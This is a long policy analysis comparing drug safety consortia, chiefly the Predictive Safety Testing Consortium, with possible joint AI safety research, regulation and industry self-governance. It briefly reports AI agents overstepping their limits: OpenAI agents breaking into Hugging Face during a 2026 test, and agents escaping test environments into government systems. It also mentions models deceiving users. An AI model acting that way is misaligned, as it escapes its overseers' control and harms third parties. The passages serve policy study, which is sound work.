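# Differences between drug safety consortia and joint AI safety research

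## How drug safety consortia work, and how to test the comparison with AI

A drug safety consortium is a standing arrangement in which competing drug companies pool data, samples or test methods to detect harmful drug effects earlier, for example to find out that a drug damages the liver before it has hurt many people. The companies still compete over the drugs themselves. Such consortia have existed in the United States and Europe since the 2000s. They are sometimes proposed as a model for joint AI safety research, in which two or more competing AI developers work on finding, measuring or reducing dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI models. The comparison appeals because drug companies found a way to cooperate even though they guard their secrets closely and fear lawsuits.

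Whether AI companies could do the same depends on what made it possible for drug companies. No published work appears to compare the two industries in full, so a sensible first step is to work out what one consortium needed. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), an American body founded in 2006, is a good example because its members were direct rivals and it has a twenty-year record.

### The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

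Companies test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, and toxicologists can examine the animals' organs under a microscope for injury. They can rarely do this in human trials, so they depend on safety biomarkers, which are measurable signs, such as a protein in urine, that a drug is injuring an organ. Many of the standard biomarkers are crude. A patient can lose half of their kidney function before the usual blood tests react, according to *Improving Safety Testing By Qualification of New Biomarkers* (2008) by Janet Woodcock, then deputy commissioner of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

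Drug companies had been working on better tests for years, each on its own. Woodcock noted that firms had biomarkers in-house and had not shared them. The FDA could make little use of the companies' promising tests because no independent party had checked that they worked.

In March 2006 the FDA and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path) announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. C-Path was a small non-profit in Tucson, Arizona, which the FDA, the University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International had set up a year earlier. The consortium had eight founding members, all large drug companies: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. The text of the announcement, in Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), opens with "five" companies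 but names all eight, and the Flinn Foundation's *C-Path chooses new director, members for drug safety consortium* (2006) has the same list. The FDA agreed to advise the consortium but did not join it.

The consortium had long been planned, but it became more urgent in spring 2006, when an experimental antibody, TGN1412, nearly killed volunteers in a British trial. Pharmafile's *Companies share secrets to reduce unforeseen phase I problems* (2006) linked the new consortium to the public alarm that followed.

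Seven more firms joined by November 2006, among them AstraZeneca, Amgen and Eli Lilly. By 2015 there were eighteen corporate members, according to *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a review by C-Path staff (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015). C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* page now lists five: Roche, its subsidiary Genentech, Merck, Sarepta, and Johnson & Johnson. Mergers explain a little of the decline (Merck absorbed Schering-Plough in 2009), but Pfizer, Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline were also founders and are no longer listed. Firms can leave the PSTC, which matters when using it as a model.

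A separate group works on each organ. In 2015 there were six, for the kidney, liver, skeletal muscle, heart, blood vessels and testis. The liver group already had usable tests to improve on. Their main fault is that the two enzymes they measure also occur in muscle, so a patient with a muscle disease can seem to have a damaged liver. For blood vessels and the testis, doctors had no test for drug injury in humans. The blood vessel group found candidates in animals but then ran into differences between species. The heart group had a more modest success, showing that a protein in rats' blood can be used to flag drugs likely to enlarge the heart, so companies don't have to give the animals MRI scans.

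In *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, Woosley (2010), then C-Path's president, described how a group turns private tests into shared ones. The companies first sign a legal agreement and set up a coordinating committee. Each group then writes down the scope of its work before its members exchange methods and results. The FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), give advice along the way. When the scientists agree, the consortium submits the evidence to both agencies for review. A typical C-Path group had about twenty scientists, who spoke by telephone every month and met every quarter, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Workshop Summary* of a 2010 meeting on shared cancer research.

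The central activity is exchanging test methods. One company describes exactly how it runs a test, another runs the same test in its own laboratory to see whether it gets the same answer, and C-Path collects and summarises the results. If a test also works in a rival's laboratory, it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one company's methods. For the kidney tests, which regulators accepted in 2008, the EMA recorded 20 rat studies from Merck, 19 from Novartis and 4 from the FDA. More recently, member companies gave rats a range of chemicals that injure the pancreas, along with some of their own unreleased drug candidates, and checked whether four small molecules in the blood revealed the injury.

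By C-Path's count, members have shared more than 90 animal and laboratory studies and more than ten clinical studies in support of such submissions. According to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*, a firm may patent a method developed in the consortium but must let the other members use it. Members also agree to publish the data on which they reach consensus, although C-Path lets a company limit disclosure at first. Sauer and colleagues complained in 2015 that companies using the new biomarkers were keeping the resulting data to themselves, partly to protect a competitive edge and partly because their lawyers worried about liability. At the time, C-Path was only considering an experiment with a central store for such data. The PSTC is better described as a group whose members check one another's testing methods than as one that pools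 everything they know about drug harm.

### Precompetitive work and neutral intermediaries

People in the drug industry call this kind of work precompetitive, meaning that rivals agree to share it because none of them expects to win customers by owning it alone. *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development* (Barrett, 2023) defines it similarly and adds that the boundary between precompetitive and competitive work varies between companies. Speakers at the 2010 workshop were willing to share information on toxicity, data from failed trials and standards for biomarkers, but not candidate drugs or new chemistry. Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer said that whether something is precompetitive depends on what a company does with it, rather than on what the company has.

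Companies can misjudge what is safe to share. Gregory Curt of AstraZeneca recalled that when Merck published the structure of a protein it was using to design an HIV drug, many of its employees thought it was giving away the keys to the kingdom. Merck's programme did not suffer, and the field moved faster. This is one anecdote, and people at such meetings tend to tell the ones that ended well, but it suggests that companies may at first be too cautious about sharing.

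A neutral intermediary is a body outside the member firms that holds their data, runs the shared work and controls who sees what. In the PSTC this is C-Path. Woosley argued that nobody will hand over data to an organiser who hopes to make money from it or own the patents. In 2010 C-Path accepted no money for itself from companies whose products the FDA regulates, though those companies did pay for the research. The arrangement Sauer and colleagues described in 2015 looks less strict, because members' fees and work in kind supported the PSTC alongside an FDA grant.

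A consortium can be neutral in this sense and still have company scientists among its leaders. The FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008) is a letter to the kidney group's two co-chairs, who worked for Novartis and Merck, and to the consortium's director at C-Path. Barrett lists C-Path among the bodies that people commonly regard as neutral, but notes that some still see it as centred on the United States because of where its data and funding come from.

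### What AI companies could do together

The obvious members of an AI consortium are the frontier developers, the companies that build some of the most capable AI models. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

Joint AI safety research could take several forms, and shared evaluations are the closest to the PSTC's work. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers might agree on a common test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, or run their own tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

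Developers could also share incident reports. A developer that catches its model deceiving users, or breaking out of the limits set for it, would tell the others what happened and how it found out. The drug industry has long had a very similar complaint. Bernard Munos of Eli Lilly told the 2010 workshop that when a company abandons a compound, it tends to keep quiet about it, and its rivals then spend a good deal of money rediscovering the same problem.

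Developers could also share safety methods, such as a way of training a model to be honest or a program that monitors it for problems. The PSTC is a less useful guide here, because its groups develop tools for detecting harm and leave each company to make its own drug less harmful. A method that changes how a model behaves is arguably closer to the chemistry that drug companies keep private than to a urine test that detects harm.

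Finally, members could pool computing by setting aside some of their machines for joint experiments or for outside researchers who could not otherwise afford them. The PSTC's members do something similar when they contribute laboratory work in kind. Lending machines costs a company money, while reporting an incident may hurt its reputation and handing over a training method may reduce its lead, so an arrangement that suits one form of sharing may not suit the others.

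### Six conditions

The six conditions below are an inference from the PSTC's record, and neither C-Path nor any AI company has published them as a list. A drug safety consortium meets them all, some more comfortably than others, and an AI venture on the same model would have to meet them too.

1. Someone requires or rewards the shared evidence. A drug company has to satisfy regulators that its product is safe enough to test and then to sell, so a test that regulators accept is worth money to it. The PSTC aims at exactly this acceptance, which regulators call qualification. There is a weaker form of reward as well. Sauer and colleagues doubted that the heart group's protein would ever go through qualification, yet it was still useful to any company that wanted to avoid the scans.

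2. Each member gains more than it loses by sharing. The gains can be large. At ten big drug companies in the 1990s, only about 11 percent of the compounds that entered human trials reached registration, so earlier warning of failure saves a great deal. The evidence needed to establish a new biomarker is also expensive, and the patents on such markers lie with many different firms. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, an early paper with the subtitle *A synthesis of the goals, challenges and accomplishments of the Critical Path*, offers these as the reasons for pooling the work. Against them a company has to set its fees, its scientists' time and whatever head start its private tests gave it. The balance must be positive for every member the project cannot do without, and the company with the best tests has the most to give away. In the PSTC the leaders did come in: Technology Networks'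 *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* credits Merck and Novartis with finding the kidney biomarkers, testing them and then passing their findings to the other members.

3. The law allows it. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making comfortable arrangements with one another, and a meeting of rivals to discuss research can look like one. Curt, describing a separate project to write standard contracts for cancer trials, said that a warning from a single company's lawyer would have been enough to scare off all the rest. The presence of a government institute as a trusted third party calmed them, and the US Department of Justice reviewed the proposed contract terms favourably.

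4. The output improves safety more than it improves rivals' products. A biomarker for liver injury cannot make a drug cure anything. It does help a competitor choose doses and drop bad candidates sooner, and the FDA promoted the PSTC partly on the promise of faster and cheaper drug development. But the competitor still needs a drug that works, and the consortium does not supply one.

5. Results stay valid long enough to be used. The two standard blood tests for kidney damage were 105 years old when Woosley complained about them in 2010. Human kidneys had not changed in the meantime, and a new test can expect a similarly long working life. This makes slow procedures bearable. The PSTC and a partner sent the FDA a plan for studying one panel of urine tests in September 2022, and the agency accepted the plan, which is a step short of accepting the tests, in December 2024.

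6. Circulating the results does not itself cause harm. The PSTC can promise to publish its data because a reader who learns which protein leaks from an injured kidney has learned next to nothing about how to injure one. The reasons its members have for holding data back are commercial and legal. They do not have to ask whether a published test would be useful to a poisoner.

Strength on the first condition can make up for weakness on the second. For instance, a regulator that insisted on shared evidence could make membership worthwhile for a company that would otherwise stay away. But enthusiasm among the members cannot make up for failing the third condition, because the law would then forbid the arrangement.

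### Defeating the model and designing around a difference

A difference between the two industries matters here only if it affects one of the six conditions, and most do not. Those that matter have two levels of seriousness.

A difference between drug safety and AI safety research rules out the consortium model if it removes a condition the consortium needs and no workable rule can restore it. Similarly, a rota can't help colleagues share a car to work if their offices are in different cities.

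A consortium can design around a difference between drug safety and AI safety research if rules on membership, scope, timing or access can restore the condition for cooperation that the difference removes or weakens. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) has many such rules. It limits its scope to tests for organ injury, so members don't have to share their chemistry. Its access rule lets an inventor keep a patent right without shutting out the other members, and its timing rule lets a company delay disclosure.

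Both definitions depend on the word "workable". A workable rule is one that the companies would accept and that somebody could check they were keeping. Without this requirement, one could always imagine a rule that would restore a condition in theory, such as a promise by every member never to benefit commercially from anything it learns. People will disagree about particular cases, and a new law or a new way of checking could move a difference from one category to the other.

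An analogy can also fail on one condition and still be useful on the others. If no regulator were waiting for AI developers' shared evidence, the PSTC would be a poor guide to what would keep companies in a consortium. The developers could still adopt its practice of having one company rerun another's test in its own laboratory, because that doesn't require a regulator.

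## Finding someone who will require the shared evidence

Drug companies help validate shared safety tests partly because a test that regulators accept is worth money to them. AI developers don't need an American regulator's approval to release a model, so a joint AI safety venture must find someone else who wants its results. How much this difference matters depends on how strongly the FDA's demand for evidence motivated drug companies to work together.

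### How the FDA accepts a test for every company at once

A company that wants to use a new safety test can argue for it in its FDA application for a particular drug. If the reviewers agree, they accept the test for that drug. The next company has to make the argument again, usually without seeing the first company's data.

Qualification is supposed to end this repetition. It is a regulator's formal finding that any company can rely on a measure for a stated purpose under certain conditions, such as which people will take the test and which other tests doctors must run alongside it. The FDA calls the purpose and its conditions the context of use. A company can cite the FDA's decision instead of its own evidence within that context, but must still make its own case for any other use.

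The FDA began qualifying biomarkers in 2007, and Congress wrote the current three-stage procedure into law in December 2016. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* lists the agency's targets for each review. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) used the FDA's database in *Hurry Up and Wait* to calculate how long the first two stages actually take.

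| Stage | What the applicants do | FDA's target for review | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Name the biomarker, the need for it and the proposed context of use | 3 months | Median of 6 months, or 13.4 months for letters sent since the FDA's November 2020 guidance |
| Qualification plan | Set out the evidence so far and the studies that would fill the gaps | 6 months | Median of 32 months to prepare the plan, then 14 months for review |
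| Full qualification package | Submit all the data and analyses | 10 months | 23 months for a recent liver marker |

The medians come from small samples (43 letters and 13 plans had usable review dates), but the delays are too large for sample size to explain. No law requires the FDA to meet its targets.

An AI equivalent would need an equally narrow context of use. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might accept one evaluation of hacking ability for deciding whether a company may offer a model to the public without checking users' identities. It might also require testers to give the model certain tools and a minimum computing budget. The regulator could not use the same score to judge whether the company could safely let people download and alter the model.

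### The kidney and liver markers

The PSTC's first success was qualifying kidney markers for use in rats. The FDA was still working out how to qualify biomarkers and used the consortium's kidney data as a pilot case, according to Pink Sheet's *Biomarker qualification*. In 2008 the American and European regulators accepted seven urine markers for use in animal studies, and Japan's regulator followed. One was kidney injury molecule-1, a protein that damaged kidney cells shed into the urine. Companies could now present these markers as evidence of a drug's effect on rat kidneys, but they still had no qualified marker for use in people.

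That took another ten years. The PSTC worked with a second consortium, run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that supports the US government's medical research agency. They submitted a score that combines six urine markers, three of them from the rat panel. By December 2016, the FDA's Blank and Thompson had assessed the medical evidence in *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*. The FDA qualified the score in October 2018, and BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) reported it as the first such decision for a safety marker in human trials.

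The context of use is narrow. According to C-Path, companies may use the score in the earliest trials, on healthy volunteers, when they already have some reason to suspect that the drug injures the kidney's tubules. They must also run the standard kidney tests. The score applies to a group of volunteers on the same dose, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether a particular volunteer is being harmed. Within those limits, companies can now do as they wanted and cite the score in an application to start trials or to sell a drug, and the FDA will not ask for the evidence behind it again.

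The third success was glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from an injured liver. Muscle contains very little of it, so it helps with patients whose muscle disease makes the usual liver tests hard to read. The consortium's plan was ready for review in November 2019, and the full package reached the FDA on 2 December 2023. In its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), dated 12 November 2025, the FDA limits the use of GLDH to trial participants whose standard liver enzymes are high because of muscle injury, and warns that nobody has studied the marker in people who already have liver disease. Jiri Aubrecht, one of the lead researchers, told C-Path (2025) that the work had taken more than ten years from the first study.

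While they wait for better evidence, the FDA and the EMA can also issue a letter of support, which encourages companies to try a promising marker and collect data on it but doesn't commit the regulator to accepting the results. The PSTC has such letters for markers of injury to muscle, blood vessels and the pancreas, among others. A government institute that tests AI models could probably write the same kind of letter about a shared evaluation today, since it would need no new legal power. Developers would not have to use the evaluation, but they would know that the government's own experts take it seriously.

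### How much of the pull comes from the regulator

The small number of qualified biomarkers suggests that qualification is not a powerful incentive. The FDA (2026) counted 11 on 1 January 2026, with another 63 projects in development, and *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reports that the total was still 11 at the end of July. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* counts only five of them as safety biomarkers. The PSTC contributed to three of those five (counting the whole rat panel as one), so the best-known consortium is also unusually successful.

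Companies have good reasons to avoid qualification. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) draws on a working group that included staff from Amgen, Genentech and C-Path. The group pointed out that when one party pays for the evidence, everyone else benefits too. A company that argues for a test on behalf of one drug can often get an answer sooner and keep its data private. Companies also doubt that the officials who review individual drugs will honour a qualification without asking for more evidence, although qualification is supposed to guarantee this. Friends of Cancer Research campaigns for reform of the programme, so it has some reason to emphasise the faults. But IFP's *Proxy Praxis* also found that the FDA still relies largely on case-by-case negotiation with companies.

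Secrecy seems to matter a lot here. John Stone, who worked on the 2016 law as a congressional aide, told a meeting that early drafts contained a second, private pathway, which the industry preferred. The FDA opposed it because the agency lacked the resources. Stone thought some of the enthusiasm was lost when that pathway was dropped. At the same meeting, Michael Montalto of Amgen gave a blunter explanation, that drug companies "aren't in the business of developing drug development tools".

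The FDA has started asking for data directly. In May 2026 its *Biomarker Incubator* (2026) invited companies and academics to submit human data on urinary kidney markers, to add to a collection that C-Path had begun. The six markers it named as being of special interest are the same six that make up the 2018 score. The FDA's request suggests that the prospect of qualification is not enough to get companies and academics to share such data.

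Drug companies have also pooled data without seeking regulatory qualification. In the European eTOX project, which began in 2010, thirteen companies shared reports of old animal safety studies, many of which had been sitting in company archives. Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit, handled the confidential material as a neutral intermediary. *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* (Sanz et al., 2017) described a database of roughly 8,000 studies on nearly 2,000 compounds. The companies wanted software that would predict a new compound's toxicity from its chemical structure, so that their chemists could drop compounds likely to be toxic before spending money on testing them. These predictions were useful to each company whether or not a regulator ever looked at them. It also helped that the European Union paid a large part of the project's costs.

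The OASIS consortium, formed in 2023 and centred on the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, is a less clean test. Its members include drug and farm chemical makers. They expose liver cells to compounds with known effects, then check whether images of the cells and measurements of their genes and proteins reveal which compounds are toxic. This work doesn't depend on qualifying a biomarker, but part of its appeal is the hope that regulators will come to trust cell tests and ask for fewer animal studies.

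Regulators create much of the cost of failed drugs, so eTOX doesn't show that this cost would lead companies to share data without regulation. A compound that damages the liver is a commercial disaster largely because the FDA will refuse to approve it, or will approve it with warnings that put doctors off. If companies could sell it anyway, finding the damage late would be much less expensive (lawsuits aside), and they would have less reason to pool old rat studies.

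No published work separates the effect of the general duty to prove safety from the effect of qualification. It is reasonable to infer that the duty is the main reason companies take part, and that qualification mainly affects what form the shared evidence takes. The government also encourages participation through funding. In 2025 the FDA and its parent department supplied 56 percent of C-Path's funding, or about $23.7 million.

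Both forces seem weaker for AI developers. A chemist can rarely repair a molecule that injures the liver, so the company has to abandon it and lose its investment. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in a model can often retrain it or add a filter, then release it a little later. Early warning therefore helps the developer but rarely saves an entire investment, so a greater burden falls on whoever might require the evidence.

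### What AI laws ask for in late 2026

For a joint venture, it matters most whether an AI law accepts a named, shared test as sufficient evidence for a stated purpose. If it does, a company that uses the test doesn't have to argue that its evidence is adequate. A law that only requires companies to publish and follow a safety plan lets them choose their own tests, so they don't have to use the shared one.

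California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The framework has to describe how the company takes account of national standards, international standards and practices the industry agrees on. A shared evaluation could count as one of those agreed practices, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

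The penalties don't help much. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, but a company can easily comply with a framework that promises little. SB 53 does contain one provision that resembles qualification. The state may recognise a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent to its own, and a company that follows the federal rule then satisfies the Californian one. SB 53 has no similar provision for safety tests.

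New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines start at up to $1 million. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits give someone outside the company a reason to look at its tests. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a shared test will matter only to companies that promised to use it.

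The European Union comes closer to requiring shared evidence. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drew up with the industry and the Commission published in July 2025. The code describes what a rigorous evaluation involves and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. It also allows lighter treatment of a model that does no better on relevant benchmarks than one already assessed as safe enough. The code thus more or less accepts a test score for a stated purpose, but it leaves the developer to choose the benchmarks and justify that choice.

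The Act also provides for harmonised standards, which carry more weight than the code. If Europe's standards bodies write one and the Commission accepts it, a developer that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A developer that uses neither the standard nor the code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This is very close to what qualification offers a drug company. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which gives them a reason to avoid having to defend their own methods.

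No such standard existed when the code came out, and standards take years to write. Even so, a joint AI safety venture could choose to work on an evaluation that could become part of a European standard, much as the PSTC chose its kidney tests with the FDA in mind. It could also bring in the Commission's AI Office as an adviser from the start.

China ties permission to launch a model to a common test. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to register with the authorities first, and a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets pass marks for the safety assessment. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company writes the questions itself, and the assessment is largely about what a model may say, including about politics, so it would be a poor measure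 of whether a model can help build a weapon. But a Chinese developer that skips it risks losing the right to launch, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the American laws.

### Approval before release

The most direct way to create demand for shared evidence would be to copy the FDA and forbid developers to release a frontier model until a regulator has approved it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed scheme for this, covering only the largest projects. A developer would need permission to begin a large training run and again to release the finished model, which would then be monitored. The case for the scheme is that regulators of drugs and aircraft already work this way, and that the developer has to produce the evidence before the public can be harmed. The scheme would also help a joint research venture, because every developer would need tests that the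 regulator trusts and none would want to pay for all of them alone.

Salvador acknowledged that the scheme would be hard to run. The regulator would have to define what counts as ready for release, find experiments that give reliable results, and stop developers from quietly using models it had not approved. It would also need a quick way to approve models that pose no serious danger.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments joined to a licence that depends on the results, and they think it fits frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can update a model every few weeks, and its customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, so it's hard to say what the regulator has approved. The possible harms are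 also so poorly understood that nobody can put honest probabilities on them. Harm from a model can spread to people who never used it, whereas a pill mostly endangers the person who takes it. Many firms may also help build and run a single system. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule approval out, and they think that experience with lighter rules and better testing methods could remove some of these obstacles.

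Events since then have strengthened one argument for a gate before release. Unlike a drug in a company's freezer, a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. During one safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A gate only at release would come too late for such cases, which favours Salvador's earlier gate or rules on how companies use models internally.

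Approval has made little progress in Washington. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and it stalled. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. In Britain, the committee's list of gaps in the law includes safety evidence before release, independent verification of companies' claims and a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee can only recommend such powers to the government.

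The history of drug regulation suggests that regulators can require approval for AI before good tests exist, although the weakness of present tests is a common and serious objection. The United States has required proof of a drug's safety before sale since 1938, when toxicology was crude, and the FDA qualified its first biomarkers seventy years later. The requirement gave companies a reason to improve the tests. However, a regulator that starts before the tests are good will sometimes block safe products and approve dangerous ones.

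### Other bodies that could create the demand

With no approval process for AI, the companies are planning a body of their own. OpenAI said in mid-September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on one (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said the body was tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, aimed to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, and would have no government oversight.

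The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their existing promises, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some of the planners think it has too few resources to keep up. They also hadn't decided who would be members. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be included in the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry worry that the founders could use those standards to keep rivals out, which is partly a matter for competition law.

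The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports of the plan did not say what enforcement powers the Authority would have. This is a serious omission, because FINRA's power comes from the law. Nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to it, a government agency supervises it, and a firm that it expels can't carry on that business. An AI developer that left the Authority would lose only a certificate and perhaps some goodwill, unless a legislature made membership compulsory or customers, auditors or insurers refused to deal with companies outside it.

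Auditors could supply some of that pressure. Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked against common accounting rules, and those that can't get a clean report have trouble raising money. AI auditors will have much less power until they have common rules to audit against. If the Authority certified only auditors that ran the shared evaluations, and Illinois accepted only certified auditors, a developer that refused the evaluations couldn't get a valid audit and would be breaking state law. Neither step has happened. Also, a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will tend to look for a lenient one.

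Insurers have pushed for safety evidence before. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because bad wiring was costing them money, and its mark became nearly essential for makers of electrical goods. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. If insurers charged a business more for using an untested model, or refused to cover it, the model's developer would lose customers. This could work for frequent, moderate losses, such as those caused by an agent that gives customers wrong prices or leaks their records. It would work less well for the worst dangers, because insurers set premiums from past claims and a catastrophe that hasn't happened has none. The damage could also exceed what an insurer could pay, so the premium wouldn't reflect all of it.

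Government purchasing looks like the quickest of these routes, since an agency can put a condition in a contract without waiting for a new law on AI. The American government already buys cloud computing roughly this way. Under the FedRAMP programme, a cloud provider shows once that it meets a common set of security requirements, and other agencies can then presume that the evidence is adequate. Like qualification, this avoids having to prove the same thing repeatedly, and a provider that doesn't take part generally loses federal business. A government could treat a shared AI evaluation the same way and refuse to buy models from developers that haven't run it.

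Developers would have to believe the threat, though. An agency that wants the most capable model may have only two or three suppliers to choose from, and it will be under pressure to waive the condition for the one it likes best. A purchasing rule would work better if several governments required the same evaluation, or if large banks and hospitals wrote it into their own contracts, because a developer couldn't then avoid it by persuading a single customer to waive it.

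## Deciding whether a few close rivals gain from sharing

Unless a regulator or a large customer demands shared evidence, each AI developer will consider whether it gains more than it loses by helping its rivals. Drug companies ask the same question, but they usually lose less when a competitor learns from them. The most visible difference between the two markets is that the drug industry has far more companies, but this is probably not the most important difference.

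### How concentrated the two markets are

Eli Lilly sold more medicine than any other company in 2025 but had only 5.3 percent of the world market, according to Hall (2026), in *2025 Pharma Statistics*. The ten largest companies had about 45 percent, and the twenty largest had 67 percent. Allianz Trade's *Balancing innovation, regulation and market expansion* (2025) puts the top ten closer to 50 percent. Thousands of smaller firms make up the rest. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that 7,057 companies had a drug in active development in 2026. Lloyd (2026), in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, counted 22,940 drugs in development, of which Roche had the most, with 262.

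Figures for AI are rougher, partly because developers sell subscriptions, charge by use and give some models away. Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied about 88 percent of the language-model use that businesses bought for their own software. That estimate is a year old and excludes consumers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) listed six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers, there are perhaps a dozen serious contenders.

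Comparing these totals exaggerates the difference, because prescription drugs aren't all one market. A cancer patient can't take a heart drug instead. Among companies treating a single disease, sales can be as concentrated as they are among AI developers. Hall puts 2025 sales of the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs at $75.8 billion. Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound brought in $36.5 billion and Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy $31.2 billion, so the two companies' leading brands made up about 89 percent of the total.

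### What it costs to tell a rival

A drug company protects its product with patents, which usually last twenty years from filing. It has to publish the molecule to get a patent, so a competitor can read exactly what the drug is but can't sell it. If the competitor also learns that the drug raises a certain protein in rats' urine, it can test its own compounds better, but it still has no right to make the first company's drug, and the two companies may not even be treating the same disease.

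AI developers have patents too, but these are hard to enforce against a training method that a rival runs unseen in its own data centre. Developers mostly rely on keeping their methods secret and moving quickly. A secret loses its value once a rival knows it, and a lead of a few months can disappear if the rival can skip a few months' work. Employees also take know-how with them when they leave, which is one reason the industry's salaries are so high. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million.

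The leading models are also close substitutes. A business that has built its software on one company's model can often switch to another's with modest changes, and many businesses pay for several at once. So a developer can lose sales because of a shared safety test, while a drug company rarely loses any because of a kidney test. If the test shows that one model gives dangerous advice twice as often as its competitor, the competitor's sales staff will use the result to win customers.

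The obesity drugs are a useful check on this explanation because their makers are in the same position as the AI developers. Both companies' drugs carry label warnings about inflammation of the pancreas. Suppose a consortium offered a more sensitive blood test for pancreatic injury, and one firm suspected that its own drug would do worse than its rival's. That firm would have a strong commercial reason to stay away, even though the test would reveal nothing about how to make either drug. Such overlaps are common. Lloyd told PharmaVoice that most large drug companies still work in most areas, even if their pipelines have begun to diverge. But a consortium that studies a whole organ can draw on many companies and many kinds of drug, so it doesn't depend on one pair of rivals.

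### When cooperation produces more research

Economists have a standard model of rivals that do research together and then compete for customers. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) model two identical firms selling the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do. The research lowers its own production costs, and part of the benefit spills over to lower the other firm's costs too. Each firm then decides how much to produce.

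The leak is the spillover, written here as s. It is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rival without payment, so s = 0 means that nothing leaks and s = 1 means that the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the work. If the firms choose their research separately, each one's effort is

(a − A)(2 − s) / [4.5bg − (2 − s)(1 + s)]

and if they choose it together, to make their combined profit as large as possible, each one's effort is

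(a − A)(1 + s) / [4.5bg − (1 + s)²].

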